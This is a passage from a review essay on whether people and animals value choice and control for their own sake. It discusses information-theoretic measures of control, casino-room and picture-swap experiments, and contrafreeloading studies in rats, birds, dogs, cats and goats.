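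It would help to add forced trials that pay a little more, say €1.05 or €1.20, and let people choose between the two kinds of trial outside the scanner. Suppose a person is indifferent between picking a card for €1 and taking an assigned card for €1.10. If the striatal response reflects how much they want each kind of trial, the two symbols should produce about the same activity. If the choice symbol produces much more, the extra activity probably reflects something other than wanting.

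To test for learned value, the experimenters could train people for several days on a game with new symbols, in which picking for themselves usually pays less than following the computer, and then return to the equal cards. If the response to choice shrinks after this training, at least part of its strength came from what choosing had recently brought. A response that survives could still come from a lifetime in which choosing led to good results. Unless a desire simply consists in such reward responses, as some philosophers hold, a scan can't show whether someone who came to like choosing in that way now wants it only as a means. To find that out, the experimenters would have to see what people do when they know that choosing will bring them nothing.

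## Separating control over outcomes from the act of choosing

In most of the tests so far, the free option offered people a choice and also seemed to give them some control over the outcome. The review *Born to Choose* attributes the appeal of choice to this control, which helps animals and people get good outcomes and avoid bad ones. If the appeal comes from control, they should care less about a choice that doesn't affect the outcome. To test this, experimenters have to vary how much a choice affects the outcome without removing the choice, so they need a way to measure that effect.

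### Measuring control in bits

Imagine a box with two buttons and a lamp. The left button turns the lamp red 90% of the time and blue 10% of the time, and the right button does the reverse. If you press the buttons equally often, red and blue are equally common, so a friend who can't see your hands has one bit of uncertainty about the colour. Once she sees which button you pressed, her uncertainty falls to

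−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing, such as an action, reduces uncertainty about another, such as its outcome. Here it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If each button always gave its own colour, it would be 1 bit. If both buttons gave red 90% of the time, it would be zero, because seeing your hands wouldn't help your friend guess the colour.

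Mutual information depends on your habits as well as on the box. If you press the left button 90% of the time, it drops to 0.21 bits, and if you always press left, it drops to zero. But if you always press left because you love red, you haven't lost any control, since the right button still works.

*Instrumental divergence* doesn't have this problem, because it measures only how far the outcome probabilities of the available actions differ from one another. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, calculates it by averaging the probabilities for the two actions and then measuring how far each action is from that average:

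divergence = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁ ÷ P\*) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂ ÷ P\*)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an outcome after the first and second action, P\* is halfway between them, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. For the two buttons, P\* is 50% for each colour. The left button contributes half of

0.9 log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53

and the right button contributes the same amount, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

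This equals the mutual information because you were pressing the buttons equally often. Mutual information also measures how far each action's outcomes are from the overall mix of outcomes, but it weights each action by how often you use it. With equal use, the weights are both one half and the overall mix is P\*, so the two formulas are identical. If you press left 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.21 bits but the divergence is still 0.53. (Empowerment uses whichever mix of actions makes the mutual information greatest.)

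Liljeholm applies the measure to the outcomes themselves, not to how much anyone wants them. Suppose one button gives food and the other gives water, and you are equally hungry and thirsty. The outcomes are equally valuable to you now, but after a large meal you would want water more and be glad that the buttons differ. The drawback is that the measure also counts differences nobody cares about, so two buttons that give different shades of grey score as highly as two that give food and poison.

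### A casino with two kinds of room

In 2016, Mistry and Liljeholm used instrumental divergence to test whether people like having control when it doesn't affect how much they earn. They had 24 students play in an imaginary casino with four slot machines that gave coloured tokens. Two machines gave one colour 70% of the time and a second colour 30% of the time. The other two gave a third colour 70% of the time and the second colour 30%. Before each round, students picked one of two rooms, and for the next six plays they could use only the two machines in that room.

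Some rooms had two machines of the same kind, so it made no difference which one a student played, and the divergence was zero. Mixed rooms had one machine of each kind and a divergence of 0.7 bits, because the token identified the machine 70% of the time, which is worth one bit, and had a colour shared by both machines the rest of the time, which is worth zero.

Students first practised on each machine until they could estimate its odds to within 20 percentage points. In the 12 most important rounds, all the machines paid the same average, $1.70 in imaginary money, and were equally unpredictable. Students still tended to pick the mixed room. Their average preference was about one standard deviation above an even split, a large effect, though 24 people is a small sample.

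The mixed rooms also had more variety, with three possible colours instead of two. To check whether this explained the preference, Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment with 24 more students. One room in each pair was on "auto-play", where the computer alternated between the two machines, giving plenty of variety but no control. Students picked the mixed room significantly more often when they could play it themselves than when the computer would play it.

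The second experiment also separates choosing from control. Students more strongly preferred to play for themselves when both rooms were mixed than when both had matching machines. They could choose between two machines in either case, but their choice affected the token's colour only in the mixed rooms. Students were evenly split between a mixed room on auto-play and a matching room they could play themselves. If they had simply liked choosing, they should have preferred the matching room, unless the greater variety in the mixed room was equally attractive.

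### Colours that might be worth money later

The amounts of money were equal only while the tokens kept their values. The values changed every fourth round on average, always after students had picked a room. In some rounds, one kind of machine paid an average of $2.30 and the other $1.60. A student in a mixed room could then play the better machine and get $2.30 on average. A student in a matching room had only one kind, and would get $1.95 on average if the two kinds were equally likely. The mixed room was therefore worth 35 cents more per play in these rounds. If such a change happens in one round in four, the advantage is about 9 cents per play overall, which gives students an instrumental reason to prefer the mixed room.

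The same calculation weakens the claim that students gave up money for control. Mistry and Liljeholm treated the mixed room as the worse one when its machines averaged $1.95 and the matching room paid $2.30. But a student who used the better machine in the mixed room would also have got $2.30. When the matching room paid $1.60, that student would have earned 70 cents more in the mixed room. Someone interested only in money would therefore be indifferent in the first case and strongly prefer the mixed room in the second. The students chose roughly this way, and in the first case their choices did not differ significantly from an even split.

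Norton and Liljeholm (2020), in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, dealt with part of this problem. They scanned 30 students playing a similar game and excluded four from the analysis for head movement or faulty images. This time the students played for real money, and each received the winnings from one randomly selected round, up to $15. Students again picked the mixed room more often when they could play it themselves.

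The researchers then compared three models of how people value a room. One counted only the average payoff of its machines. Another also counted only money, but it took into account how often each student actually played the better machine. The third added something for control:

value of room = expected money + w × divergence

Here w is how much a particular student cares about divergence. Each model's score measures how badly it predicts the students' choices, with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. In rounds where at least one room offered real control, the model with divergence scored 18.7, the model that allowed for skill 21.1, and the simplest model 22.3. There were only about 16 such rounds per student, and random guessing would score about 22. So the simplest model was no better than guessing, and adding divergence improved the score modestly. In the remaining rounds,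 where divergence couldn't give anyone control, the simplest model did slightly better than the one with divergence (35.2 against 36.3).

The scans gave a similar result. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracks the value of things as different as food and clothes. The model with divergence fit this activity better than the simplest model did, but its advantage over the model that allowed for skill was borderline. As with the striatum, this result doesn't show whether people wanted control for itself or for the money it might bring.

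All three models also assumed that students expected the tokens to keep their latest values, so none accounted for students who wanted to be ready for a change.

### Planning for change instead of liking control

A simple example with invented numbers shows how far thinking ahead can go. Suppose red and blue tokens will each turn out to be worth either €1 or −€1, with equal probability. In a room where both machines give red, you will win or lose a euro, and your average is zero. In a room where one machine gives red and the other blue, you can pick the better colour once you know the values. You will lose only if both colours are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so your average is

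0.75 × €1 − 0.25 × €1 = €0.50

You would prefer the second room even if you had no interest in control for its own sake.

*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) tested this explanation with 120 people online, who could earn up to $7 on top of a basic payment. The colours had new values in every round, some of them negative, and people saw them only after picking a room. One model treated divergence as a reward, like the third model above. Another calculated a person's earnings in each room across a range of possible values, assuming they would pick the better machine each time. This planning model predicted people's choices best. It also earned the most in simulations, so people had a good financial reason to choose as it did.

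Liljeholm concludes that people use divergence to plan and do not find it rewarding in itself, whereas earlier experiments had suggested that people might value control intrinsically. But part of the planning model's better score may come from its smaller penalty for having one parameter fewer than the other model. People also avoided rooms with zero divergence even when the computer was going to play, perhaps because two identical machines looked dull, and neither model predicted this.

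The preference for control was also small. When people could play both rooms themselves, they picked the one with more divergence 58% of the time, compared with 54% when the computer would play both. The result shows only that people's behavior can be explained without a separate preference for divergence. It doesn't rule out a preference for choosing itself, because every model included a fixed bonus for rooms that people could play themselves.

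People who reported more unusual experiences, such as odd perceptions and beliefs, had a weaker preference for playing themselves rather than using auto-play (a correlation of −0.34). Liljeholm suggests that they may feel in control even when they aren't, which would make auto-play more attractive to them. Carelessness could also produce this correlation, because a person who clicks at random will say yes to many questions about unusual experiences and pick auto-play about half the time.

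### When choices come apart from outcomes

The casino experiments vary how different the actions are, but experimenters can also reduce control by making an action less likely to have its usual effect. Devine and colleagues (2024) did this in two experiments with 100 people each, using a two-stage choice test that varied the mutual information between people's choices and the eventual outcomes. People markedly preferred to choose, but this preference weakened when their actions no longer determined what they got. Devine and colleagues conclude that people prefer to choose partly because they assume that choosing is useful.

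The third experiment in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* seems to conflict with this. The 36 people from the second experiment again chose between a free option and a forced one, where the computer picked one of two pictures at random. In some blocks, the computer sometimes swapped the selected picture for the other one, on both the free and forced options. People could see the swap because a red mark moved from the selected picture to its replacement, and the researchers had assured them that the computer was working properly. Every picture paid 75% of the time.

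| Trials with a swap | Chance of getting the picture you select | Mutual information with the picture | Mutual information with the reward | Free option taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 69% |
| 15% | 85% | 0.39 bits | 0 | about 67% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0 | about 64% |

The table's values in bits assume that people select the two free pictures equally often. By that measure, people lost 88% of their control over the picture when the computer swapped it on 30% of trials, but their preference for the free option fell by only 5.4 points, from 19 points above an even split to about 14. With swaps on 15% of trials, it fell by 2.4 points. The overall trend was not statistically significant, so neither drop was clear evidence of a decline.

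Measuring control in bits can exaggerate the loss, since people don't necessarily experience control on that scale. A simpler measure is how much more likely a picture is to appear when a person selects it than when they select the other one. The difference is 100 percentage points with no swaps and 40 points with 30% swaps. By this measure, people lost 60% of their control and about 28% of their preference. The preference still fell less than one would expect if it depended entirely on controlling the picture.

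The tasks probably differ most in what people lost control over. Devine and colleagues weakened the connection between choices and eventual outcomes, while Munuera's team weakened the connection between choices and pictures. All the pictures were equally likely to lead to a reward, so people in Munuera's task had no control over the reward even without the swaps.

People may have believed that they had control over the outcomes, however. After a trial without a swap, they tended to stick with the picture if it had paid and were more likely to switch if it hadn't, which makes sense if they thought one picture might be better than the other. Choosing a picture would then still seem useful when the computer swapped it 30% of the time, because they would get the one they wanted on 70% of trials instead of 50%.

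After a swap, people tended to repeat their selection whether or not they had received a reward. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep control when something threatens it. A simpler explanation is that people ignored the result because it came from a picture they hadn't selected. A careful reasoner would have used it to learn about that other picture, but people often don't reason that carefully about results they didn't intend.

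The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial drop. Scaling the researchers' margin of error to the observed change suggests that the true effect of 30% swaps could be anything from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 15, and a fall that large would remove most of the preference. The more often the computer swapped the pictures, the less likely people were to return to the free option after taking the forced one, which is a clear sign that they lost some interest in choosing. But those who had just taken the free option were as likely as before to take it again.

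So the two results are compatible. People may like choosing mainly because it usually helps, and keep choosing as long as they think it still might help. This would also fit the video game experiments of Sullivan-Toole and colleagues, in which a trivial choice seemed to motivate students only after they had experienced useful ones. People may also have a separate taste for choosing that swaps don't affect. In that case, the preference should weaken when choices stop affecting outcomes, as Devine and colleagues found, but never disappear.

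Raising the swap rate to 50% would help to decide between these explanations, because selecting a picture would then have no effect on which one appears. The researchers should tell participants this, and also that all the pictures pay equally. If participants still preferred the free option, they would have to like something about selecting a picture other than control over the outcome.

A person who wants control for its own sake, and wants choice as an instance of it, would lose interest in a choice that controls nothing. So if the preference for choosing disappeared in such cases, that would not show that people want to choose only because it gets them more reward. Devine and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that people want only the act of choosing, but much less against the idea that they want control for its own sake.

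A test for that second desire must give people control over something from which they expect to gain nothing. Researchers could repeat the casino experiment with tokens that are always worth €1, whatever their colour, and tell people that this will never change. A preference for mixed rooms could then no longer come from planning for a change in value. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference in their experiment might have been weaker or absent if the values had been fixed.

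The preference could still come from a liking for particular colours or for variety. The tester could deal with both by having the auto-play room repeat the sequence of colours that the person produced in an earlier round. People would then choose between playing and watching, in both the mixed room and the matching room. A stronger preference for playing in the mixed room than in the matching room would suggest that they want to control the colours. A preference for playing over watching in the matching room would suggest that they like choosing even when it changes nothing, provided that watching isn't more boring.

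### Control when there is nothing to win

Some evidence about control comes from experiments with no payoffs to equalise. In the 1960s, the biologist Lee Kavanau gave captive white-footed mice switches for the lights in their enclosures. When he turned the lights up, the mice turned them down, and when he turned the lights off, they turned them up again. They also switched off a motorised running wheel when he had started it, even though they would start it themselves and run in it.

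A preference for a certain brightness can't explain why the mice changed the lights in both directions. But the experiment had no yoked mouse whose lights changed in the same way without its doing anything, so the mice may just have liked changes in light. When the lights are already bright, only darkening them produces a large change. The mice may also have been undoing a disturbance, since each reversal brought back something close to the light they had just been used to. These explanations fit the wheel results less well, because the mice treated the same moving wheel differently depending on who had started it. Even so, the wheel may have frightened the mice when it started unexpectedly.

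Unlike many experiments on the benefits of control, Kavanau's shows animals acting to change what happens to them. In that sense the mice wanted something, and it may have been control. To test this, one could let a mouse choose between two compartments with identical changes in light. In one, the mouse would make the changes itself with a switch, and in the other, a recording of its earlier switching would make them. A warning sound before each change would make the recorded changes less surprising.

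Human infants also seem to enjoy having effects on things. In 1972, Watson and Ramey put mobiles above the cribs of eight-week-old babies for ten minutes a day over two weeks. For some of the babies, pressing their heads against a special pillow made the mobile turn. Other babies had a mobile that turned regardless of what they did, or one that stayed still. The babies who could turn the mobile began to press the pillow more often, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed at it a lot.

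The comparison with a mobile that turned by itself makes it unlikely that the babies smiled merely because they saw something move. But the comparison wasn't fully yoked, because that mobile didn't copy the movements another baby had produced. A baby who controls a mobile sees it turn while she is awake and active, and more often as she learns to press. The mothers also knew how their babies had behaved, and may have been more likely to notice a smile when the baby seemed to be achieving something.

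The smiles suggest that the babies enjoyed control, but enjoying something is different from wanting it. Their increased pressing is closer to evidence of wanting, but a baby who only wanted to see the mobile turn would also press more. The babies without control had no way to show how much they wanted that. A better test would place a mobile the baby controls on one side and a yoked mobile that repeats its movements a little later on the other, and see which way the baby turns her head.

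Adults respond to control in less obvious ways. Eitam, Karsh and colleagues had people press the key that matched the position of a circle on a screen. People responded faster when the circle flashed as soon as they pressed the key than when the flash was delayed or the key press had no visible effect. Other researchers have since replicated the basic finding.

The delayed flash is a useful control because people saw the same flash after the same action. This makes it unlikely that flashes speed people up just by being interesting or exciting. But besides giving people a feeling of control, an immediate flash confirms that the computer has registered the key press, so they can get ready for the next circle sooner. Yoking the flashes to another person's key presses would remove their connection with the action, though some would still come at the right moment by chance.

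Speed alone doesn't show that people want control, since they might respond faster without caring about the flash or even noticing that it helps. In a later experiment, Karsh and Eitam asked people to choose at random which of four keys to press. People still pressed a key more often when it was more likely to produce a flash. This is better evidence, because they were selecting actions that had effects. But the light itself may have been rewarding, which is called sensory reinforcement, or people may have been following a habit they didn't endorse, since they were supposed to be pressing at random.

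Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux's (1986) experiment on infant rhesus monkeys is the clearest use of a yoked condition. Some monkeys grew up in cages where they could operate devices to get food, water and treats. Whenever they did, yoked monkeys in other cages received the same things without any control over them. When the monkeys were several months old, those with control explored an unfamiliar playroom more and got used to a frightening mechanical toy sooner.

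Both sets of monkeys received the same treats, so the treats alone can't explain the difference. But the monkeys with control could get them when they were hungry or thirsty, while the yoked monkeys had to take them whenever they came. The monkeys with control also got more practice at handling objects, which may have made the playroom less strange. Monkeys living in the same group probably influenced one another, so the number of independent observations was smaller than the number of monkeys.

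Even if control did make these monkeys braver, the experiment shows only that they benefited from it. They could never choose between the two kinds of cage. The researchers could have let monkeys that knew both cages move between them, to see whether the animals would rather operate a device for their treats or receive the same treats automatically.

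## Testing whether animals prefer food they must work for

Researchers have offered many animals a choice between free food and food they must work for. In a typical experiment, a rat can eat pellets from an open dish or press a lever to get identical pellets one at a time. Many rats press the lever even though the dish is full, a behavior psychologists call *contrafreeloading*. *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (Neuringer, 1969) reported it in pigeons and rats and concluded that producing food can be its own reward. If so, the animals want control over their food as well as the food itself. But a lever also gives a rat something to do, a click to listen to and information about whether the lever still works, and the rat may want any of these rather than control.

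### Two ways of scoring the test

An animal is *willing* to contrafreeload if it does any work for food while free food remains. It *prefers* to do so if it earns more than half of its food, or if it usually goes to the working feeder first. Even willingness is surprising, because an animal that wanted the most food for the least effort would do no work. For this reason, van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023), in *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots*, see no good reason to set the threshold for contrafreeloading at half.

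The trouble with willingness is that an animal can show it by accident. Suppose a dog wants the free food but wanders to the wrong feeder at one meal in ten. The chance that it does so at least once in ten meals is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so most dogs like this would count as willing.

Measuring preference by the amount eaten has a different flaw, because an animal that empties two equally full feeders gets exactly half of its food by working, whatever it prefers. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, gave 17 pet cats equal amounts of food on a tray and in a puzzle that they had to empty with their paws. Two cats got exactly 50% of their food from the puzzle, and the four that got the largest shares from it all ate most of what they were given. These cats may just have finished the tray and moved on to the puzzle.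 A tester can avoid this problem by putting more food in each feeder than the animal can eat.

The two measures of preference can also give different results. The grey parrots tested by van Zeeland and colleagues could eat pellets from two bowls or pick them out through holes in two pipes. When fresh food arrived, most birds went to a bowl first, yet over the whole day the healthy ones got 39% of their food from the pipes. They probably ate from the bowls until they were no longer very hungry and then turned to the pipes. Someone who recorded only first visits, or watched for only ten minutes, would have missed most of the feeding from the pipes.

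An animal can also be expected to do some work while it finds out which feeder is better. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999) point out in *Contrafreeloading in starlings* that great tits with two unfamiliar feeding places try both and then use the better one almost exclusively. Contrafreeloading is more puzzling because it continues after the animal knows where the free food is. A tester can check whether the animal knows this by making it hungry and seeing where it goes.

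### Training, effort and hunger

In 1963, Jensen published the experiment that started this research. Rats learned to press a lever for food, then got a dish of free pellets as well. Rats that had made 40 rewarded presses in training got about 20% of their food by pressing the lever, while rats that had made 1,280 got about 75% that way.

This is hard to explain by a desire for control. A rat that has got food from a lever 40 times presumably knows that the lever works. It can't learn much more about what it controls from another 1,240 presses, but those presses can strengthen a habit and give the lever many more chances to become a conditioned reinforcer.

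Practice can make animals favour a harder route to food even when it offers no extra control. Six rats ran down a long alley to food 90 times and down an alley half as long 45 times. When they could choose, they took the long alley on 80% of the first 15 trials, then came to prefer the short one. Four rats with equal practice in both alleys preferred the short one throughout.

Welker and Weidenman (1978), in *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food...?*, found little evidence that untrained animals start working for food when free food is available. In one experiment they describe, four untrained rats lived for about 100 days in chambers with a lever and a dish of pellets. They averaged between 8 and 53 presses a day and earned between 2.1% and 13.5% of their food. They rarely used the lever even though they had pressed it often enough to discover what it did.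 Pigeons started working more readily. Neuringer put two untrained birds in chambers with free grain, and within four days one was pecking a key for grain and the other was working a switch in the floor, up to 300 times a day.

Practice has mattered less in some recent experiments. Earlier experience with food puzzles made no significant difference to the cats, nor to the 38 dogs that Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) tested in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*. In *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) spent a week training six of their 12 birds to dig seeds out of wood shavings and to peck through plastic wrap. The training had no significant effect when one of the containers was open, but it made the birds spend more time at the hardest container when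 the other one also took some work. None of these experiments varied practice nearly as much as Jensen's did, so they don't overturn that result.

Harder work reduces the share of food that animals earn. According to Steve Osborne's 1977 review of the field, rats earned 65% of their food when each pellet took one press, and 11% when each took 21. The share gives a misleading idea of how much they worked, though. A rat that ate 100 pellets would have pressed 65 times in the first case and

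11 × 21 = 231 times

in the second. If the rats ate about as much in both cases, they pressed more than three times as often when they earned the smaller share. A tester should therefore report the number of responses as well as the share.

If animals work for food because the task is new, their interest should fade over repeated sessions. It sometimes does, but the parrots showed no decline over four weeks, and some goats became more interested. In *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, Rosenberger, Simmler and colleagues (2020) let 57 goats take a piece of dry pasta through an open door or slide another door open to get one. For the 27 dwarf goats, the estimated chance of picking the closed door rose from 30% on the first trial to 53% on the tenth. For the 30 dairy goats, it stayed at about 43%. However, ten trials in one day is a short test, and the dwarf goats may have been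 nervous at first.

Hunger usually reduces contrafreeloading, but not in every comparison. Starlings worked less after eight hours without food than when they hadn't been deprived, but four hours made no significant difference. Hungry budgerigars spent less time at the hardest container, but hunger didn't significantly change which container they visited first. Dogs whose owners rated them as heavier went to the working feeder first more often, perhaps because they were less hungry. These results don't help much in choosing between explanations, because a hungry animal would put off exploring, playing or exercising control until it had eaten.

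### Which animals do it

Rothkoff and colleagues list more than twenty kinds of animal that researchers have tested. Nearly all were willing to do some work for food, but fewer preferred it to free food. Starlings, crows and kea (a New Zealand parrot) have shown this preference, while results for rats, pigs and hens are mixed. Captive maned wolves got about half their food by searching through vegetation, although food was also available on a tray, according to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*. Tarte found in 1981 that young adults preferred pressing a lever for sweets or cash to simply taking them, and more strongly than older people did.

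| Animals | The work | Did any work | Preferred to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 cats | Scooping food out of a puzzle | 15 | None |
| 38 dogs | Sniffing out food in a fleece mat | 30 visited the mat first at least once | 1 |
| 12 budgerigars, not hungry | Digging through shavings, sometimes under plastic wrap | 10 | 6 |
| 57 goats | Sliding a door open | 53 | On average, slightly under half of choices |
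| 11 healthy grey parrots | Picking pellets out of a pipe | Most | On average, 39% of food earned |

The dogs clearly preferred the free food. Rothkoff and colleagues counted a dog as preferring to work if it visited the mat first at 8 or more of its 10 meals. Only one of the 38 dogs did, and about two would have if all the dogs had chosen at random, so this result is no evidence of a preference for working. By the same standard, 22 dogs preferred the tray. Even so, every dog at some point left the tray for the mat while the tray still held food, and then returned to the tray.

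The goats' willingness to open the closed door is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a goat that chose doors at random would almost certainly open the closed one at least once in ten trials. Rosenberger and colleagues argue that the goats weren't choosing at random, since the dwarf goats changed their choices over time and the dairy goats walked faster to the closed door than to the open one. But the dwarf goats began to approach the open door faster even as they chose it less, so speed is not a consistent sign of preference.

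Tao and colleagues counted six budgerigars as strong contrafreeloaders because they spent over half their time at the harder container. On some of those trials, however, both containers took work, so the birds had no free food to turn down. The birds could also spend time at a container without eating from it. Untrained birds failed to get any food on 27 of the 37 trials in which they spent time at the wrapped container. In trials with an open container, across all levels of hunger, the birds went first to the open food about as often as to food under shavings (30 first visits against 32), but they preferred open food to wrapped food (41 against 24).

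Cats may do little work for food because their ancestors caught it by waiting, whereas starlings and pigeons search for it. But budgerigars also search widely for seeds in the wild, and as a group they had no clear preference between free food and food they had to work for. Domestication could matter too. Red jungle fowl, the ancestors of chickens, work for more of their food than hens bred to lay many eggs, but goats bred for milk worked about as much as goats that weren't. These differences don't show that some species want control less than others, since a cat that doesn't want to work for food may still want control over where it sleeps.

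### Lights and sounds that come with the food

When an animal presses a lever for a pellet, the feeder usually clicks and a light may come on, whereas taking food from a dish produces neither. The animal may press the lever partly because it finds the click and light rewarding in themselves, an effect called sensory reinforcement.

In the 1970s, Wallace, Alferink and others tested whether stimulus changes, such as a light or sound that comes with the food, affect whether animals work for it. In one experiment from this period, animals earned 28% of their food when a light and a sound came with it, and almost none without them. Osborne and Shelby (1975), in *Stimulus change as a factor in response maintenance with free food available*, tested several combinations of stimuli with rats that had a dish of free pellets beside them.

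| What each press produced | How much the rats pressed |
|---|---|
| Food, light and sound | Most |
| Food and sound | Less |
| Food and light | Slightly less again |
| Food only | Little |
| Light and sound only | Almost never |

The bottom row shows that the rats were not pressing only for the light and sound. Osborne and Shelby conclude that the two served as both sensory and conditioned reinforcers. A conditioned reinforcer tends to stop working once the food stops, which would explain why the rats stopped pressing.

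Neuringer's pigeons behaved similarly. Two of them pecked about 420 and 1,200 times a day when free grain was available, but nearly stopped when pecking brought no food. The two untrained birds also worked much less once a transparent shield covered the opening where their grain appeared.

Animals raised with little stimulation seem to work more for their food, as we would expect if they find the changes rewarding. In an experiment Morgan published in 1974, rats reared in less stimulating conditions earned 42% of their food, compared with 19% for other rats. Welker and Weidenman describe a more extreme result from Coburn and Tarte. Four rats raised in bare surroundings earned 43% to 79% of their food by pressing a lever, while four raised in enriched surroundings hardly pressed at all. The rats from bare surroundings were also far more active, so they may have bumped into the lever more often.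 And a rat in a bare cage has little control as well as little stimulation, so a lack of either could explain the extra work.

According to Osborne's review, Morgan also found that rats showed no preference between earned and free food when a signal accompanied both. Only the earned food offered control, so this result suggests that rats in other experiments had been working for the signals rather than for control. Rothkoff and colleagues, however, cite Morgan and an earlier experiment by Singh as evidence that rats would rather press for food than receive it at the same rate without pressing.

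Even if Osborne's account is right, a rat that has no preference between earned and free food may still value control. Pressing the lever takes effort, so the rat must get something from pressing that makes up for the effort. That benefit might be very small, since a single press is easy, and the rat might be pressing only out of habit.

### Keeping track of other food

The best-known explanation of contrafreeloading is *information primacy*, the theory that animals work for food partly to keep track of what other food sources offer. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argue that a poor feeding place may unexpectedly become the best one, so an animal benefits from continuing to check it. For example, a starling that eats only from the best patch of lawn won't know where else to feed when that patch dries out.

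The theory predicts that animals will stop working if they can get the information more easily. To test this, Bean and colleagues gave eight starlings a dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish in which crumbs were mixed with eight times their weight of sand. To eat from the second dish, the birds had to pierce a thin plastic cover and probe in the sand. The cover was transparent for four days and opaque for another four, with half the birds getting each kind first. The starlings ate more of the free crumbs when they could see into the sandy dish, and more from the sandy dish when they couldn't. Forkman had found the same pattern in gerbils.

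This is strong evidence that hidden food attracts animals for reasons other than the work. The birds pierced and probed both covers in the same way and had eaten equally from both during training. If they had simply enjoyed probing, or getting food by their own efforts, the colour of the plastic should have made no difference.

It is less clear that the starlings wanted information about the food. A few pecks would have shown what was in the dish, and its contents were the same every day, yet the birds kept eating from it for four days. Bean and colleagues suggest that the birds had to keep checking because eating changed how much food was left, but they note that this would require a starling to detect a change of less than a gram in a 450-gram dish. If the birds wanted information, they should also have favoured the opaque cover over the transparent one during training, but they didn't.

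In a second experiment, Bean and colleagues checked whether starlings learn anything useful by working. Twelve birds had four dishes with coloured rims, which held pure food, a 25% mix, a weaker mix and plain sand. The researchers then removed the best dish and filled the rest with sand, so the birds could choose only by colour. In one session, 9 of the 12 went straight to the dish that had been second best, and in the next, 9 of 11 did. So the birds had learned about dishes they did not need to use.

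But working more did not clearly help the birds learn more. They worked less after eight hours without food, and afterwards 9 of 12 picked the right dish, compared with 7 of 10 when they hadn't gone hungry. In four of the five sets of tests, the birds that picked correctly had worked more on average than those that didn't, as the theory predicts. None of these differences was significant, but with only two to four birds failing in each set, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

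Information primacy is also hard to refute. Forkman found that gerbils did less contrafreeloading when the quality of the food sources varied a lot from day to day, and attributed this to information going out of date too quickly to be worth collecting. Bean and colleagues point out that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, because in a constant environment there is nothing new to learn. Researchers could test the theory better by predicting in advance how much variation should produce the most work.

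The theory mainly concerns why contrafreeloading is useful in the wild, and leaves open what the animal wants. A starling might probe a covered dish because it wants to know what is inside, or because it likes probing under covers. Evolution could have favoured that liking because it led the bird's ancestors to useful information. Grizzly bears don't always seem to be after the food. McGowan (2007), in *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading*, found that they spent more time on devices with hidden food than on empty ones, but did not always eat what they got out.

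### A need to forage

Animals may also find foraging itself rewarding. Wild parrots spend four to six hours a day finding and handling food, while captive ones usually finish eating in under an hour. Van Zeeland and colleagues argue that parrots have a *behavioural need* to forage, a strong internal drive to do so whether or not they need the food. As evidence, they report that healthy grey parrots spent half of their foraging time at the pipes, although the bowls were always available.

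They also tested ten parrots that habitually damaged their own feathers, a problem that some researchers blame on a lack of foraging. These birds earned only 21% of their food. The feathers of birds that spent more time at the pipes tended to improve more over the four weeks, with a correlation of 0.56. With only ten birds, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Birds that were already recovering might also have been more interested in the pipes, so the result doesn't establish that foraging helped. Even if it did help, that wouldn't be evidence that the parrots wanted to forage for its own sake.

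Animals generally don't forage when it produces nothing, though we might expect them to if foraging is rewarding in itself. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* (Bessa Ferreira, Simoni and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that animals choose free food over an action that has stopped producing food, and that pigs prefer straw with food hidden in it to straw alone. But an activity may be enjoyable only when it has some chance of success. Someone who loves fishing may still refuse to fish in an empty pond, and we would not conclude that they fish only to eat.

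Bessa Ferreira and colleagues taught 58 chickens that one chamber had mealworms on the bare floor and another had mealworms hidden in litter such as straw. To test which kind of meal the birds preferred, they emptied both chambers and timed how long each bird spent in each. Chickens that often went outdoors preferred the chamber where they had searched for worms, and chickens that mostly stayed in the barn preferred the other. Since there was nothing to eat or search through during the test, a bird's choice could not depend on how hungry it became or how quickly it could eat. The litter itself could explain the result, however, since active birds might like scratching in straw whether or not it contains worms. A third chamber, with litter on the floor and worms in an open dish, would have helped to check this.

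The kind of work matters too. Orange-winged Amazon parrots opened wooden cubes to get large pellets but not to get ordinary ones, whereas the grey parrots picked ordinary pellets out of pipes. Van Zeeland and colleagues suggest that picking food out of a hole takes less effort and is closer to what parrots do naturally. Both actions give a bird control over its food, so a general desire for control doesn't predict the difference.

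### What remains for a desire for control

Animals might also work because of effectance, White's term for the urge to have effects on one's surroundings, as Rosenberger and colleagues suggest for their goats. The experiments with lights and sounds do not refute this, because the rats controlled the lights and sounds by pressing the lever. When experimenters removed them, they made the lever less stimulating but also gave the rats fewer effects to produce.

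Osborne and Shelby's results with rats still count somewhat against the control explanation. When pressing produced food without light or sound, the rats had as much control over their food as before, but they pressed little. When pressing produced only light and sound, they hardly pressed at all. So they had no strong desire to control food as such, or to control just anything.

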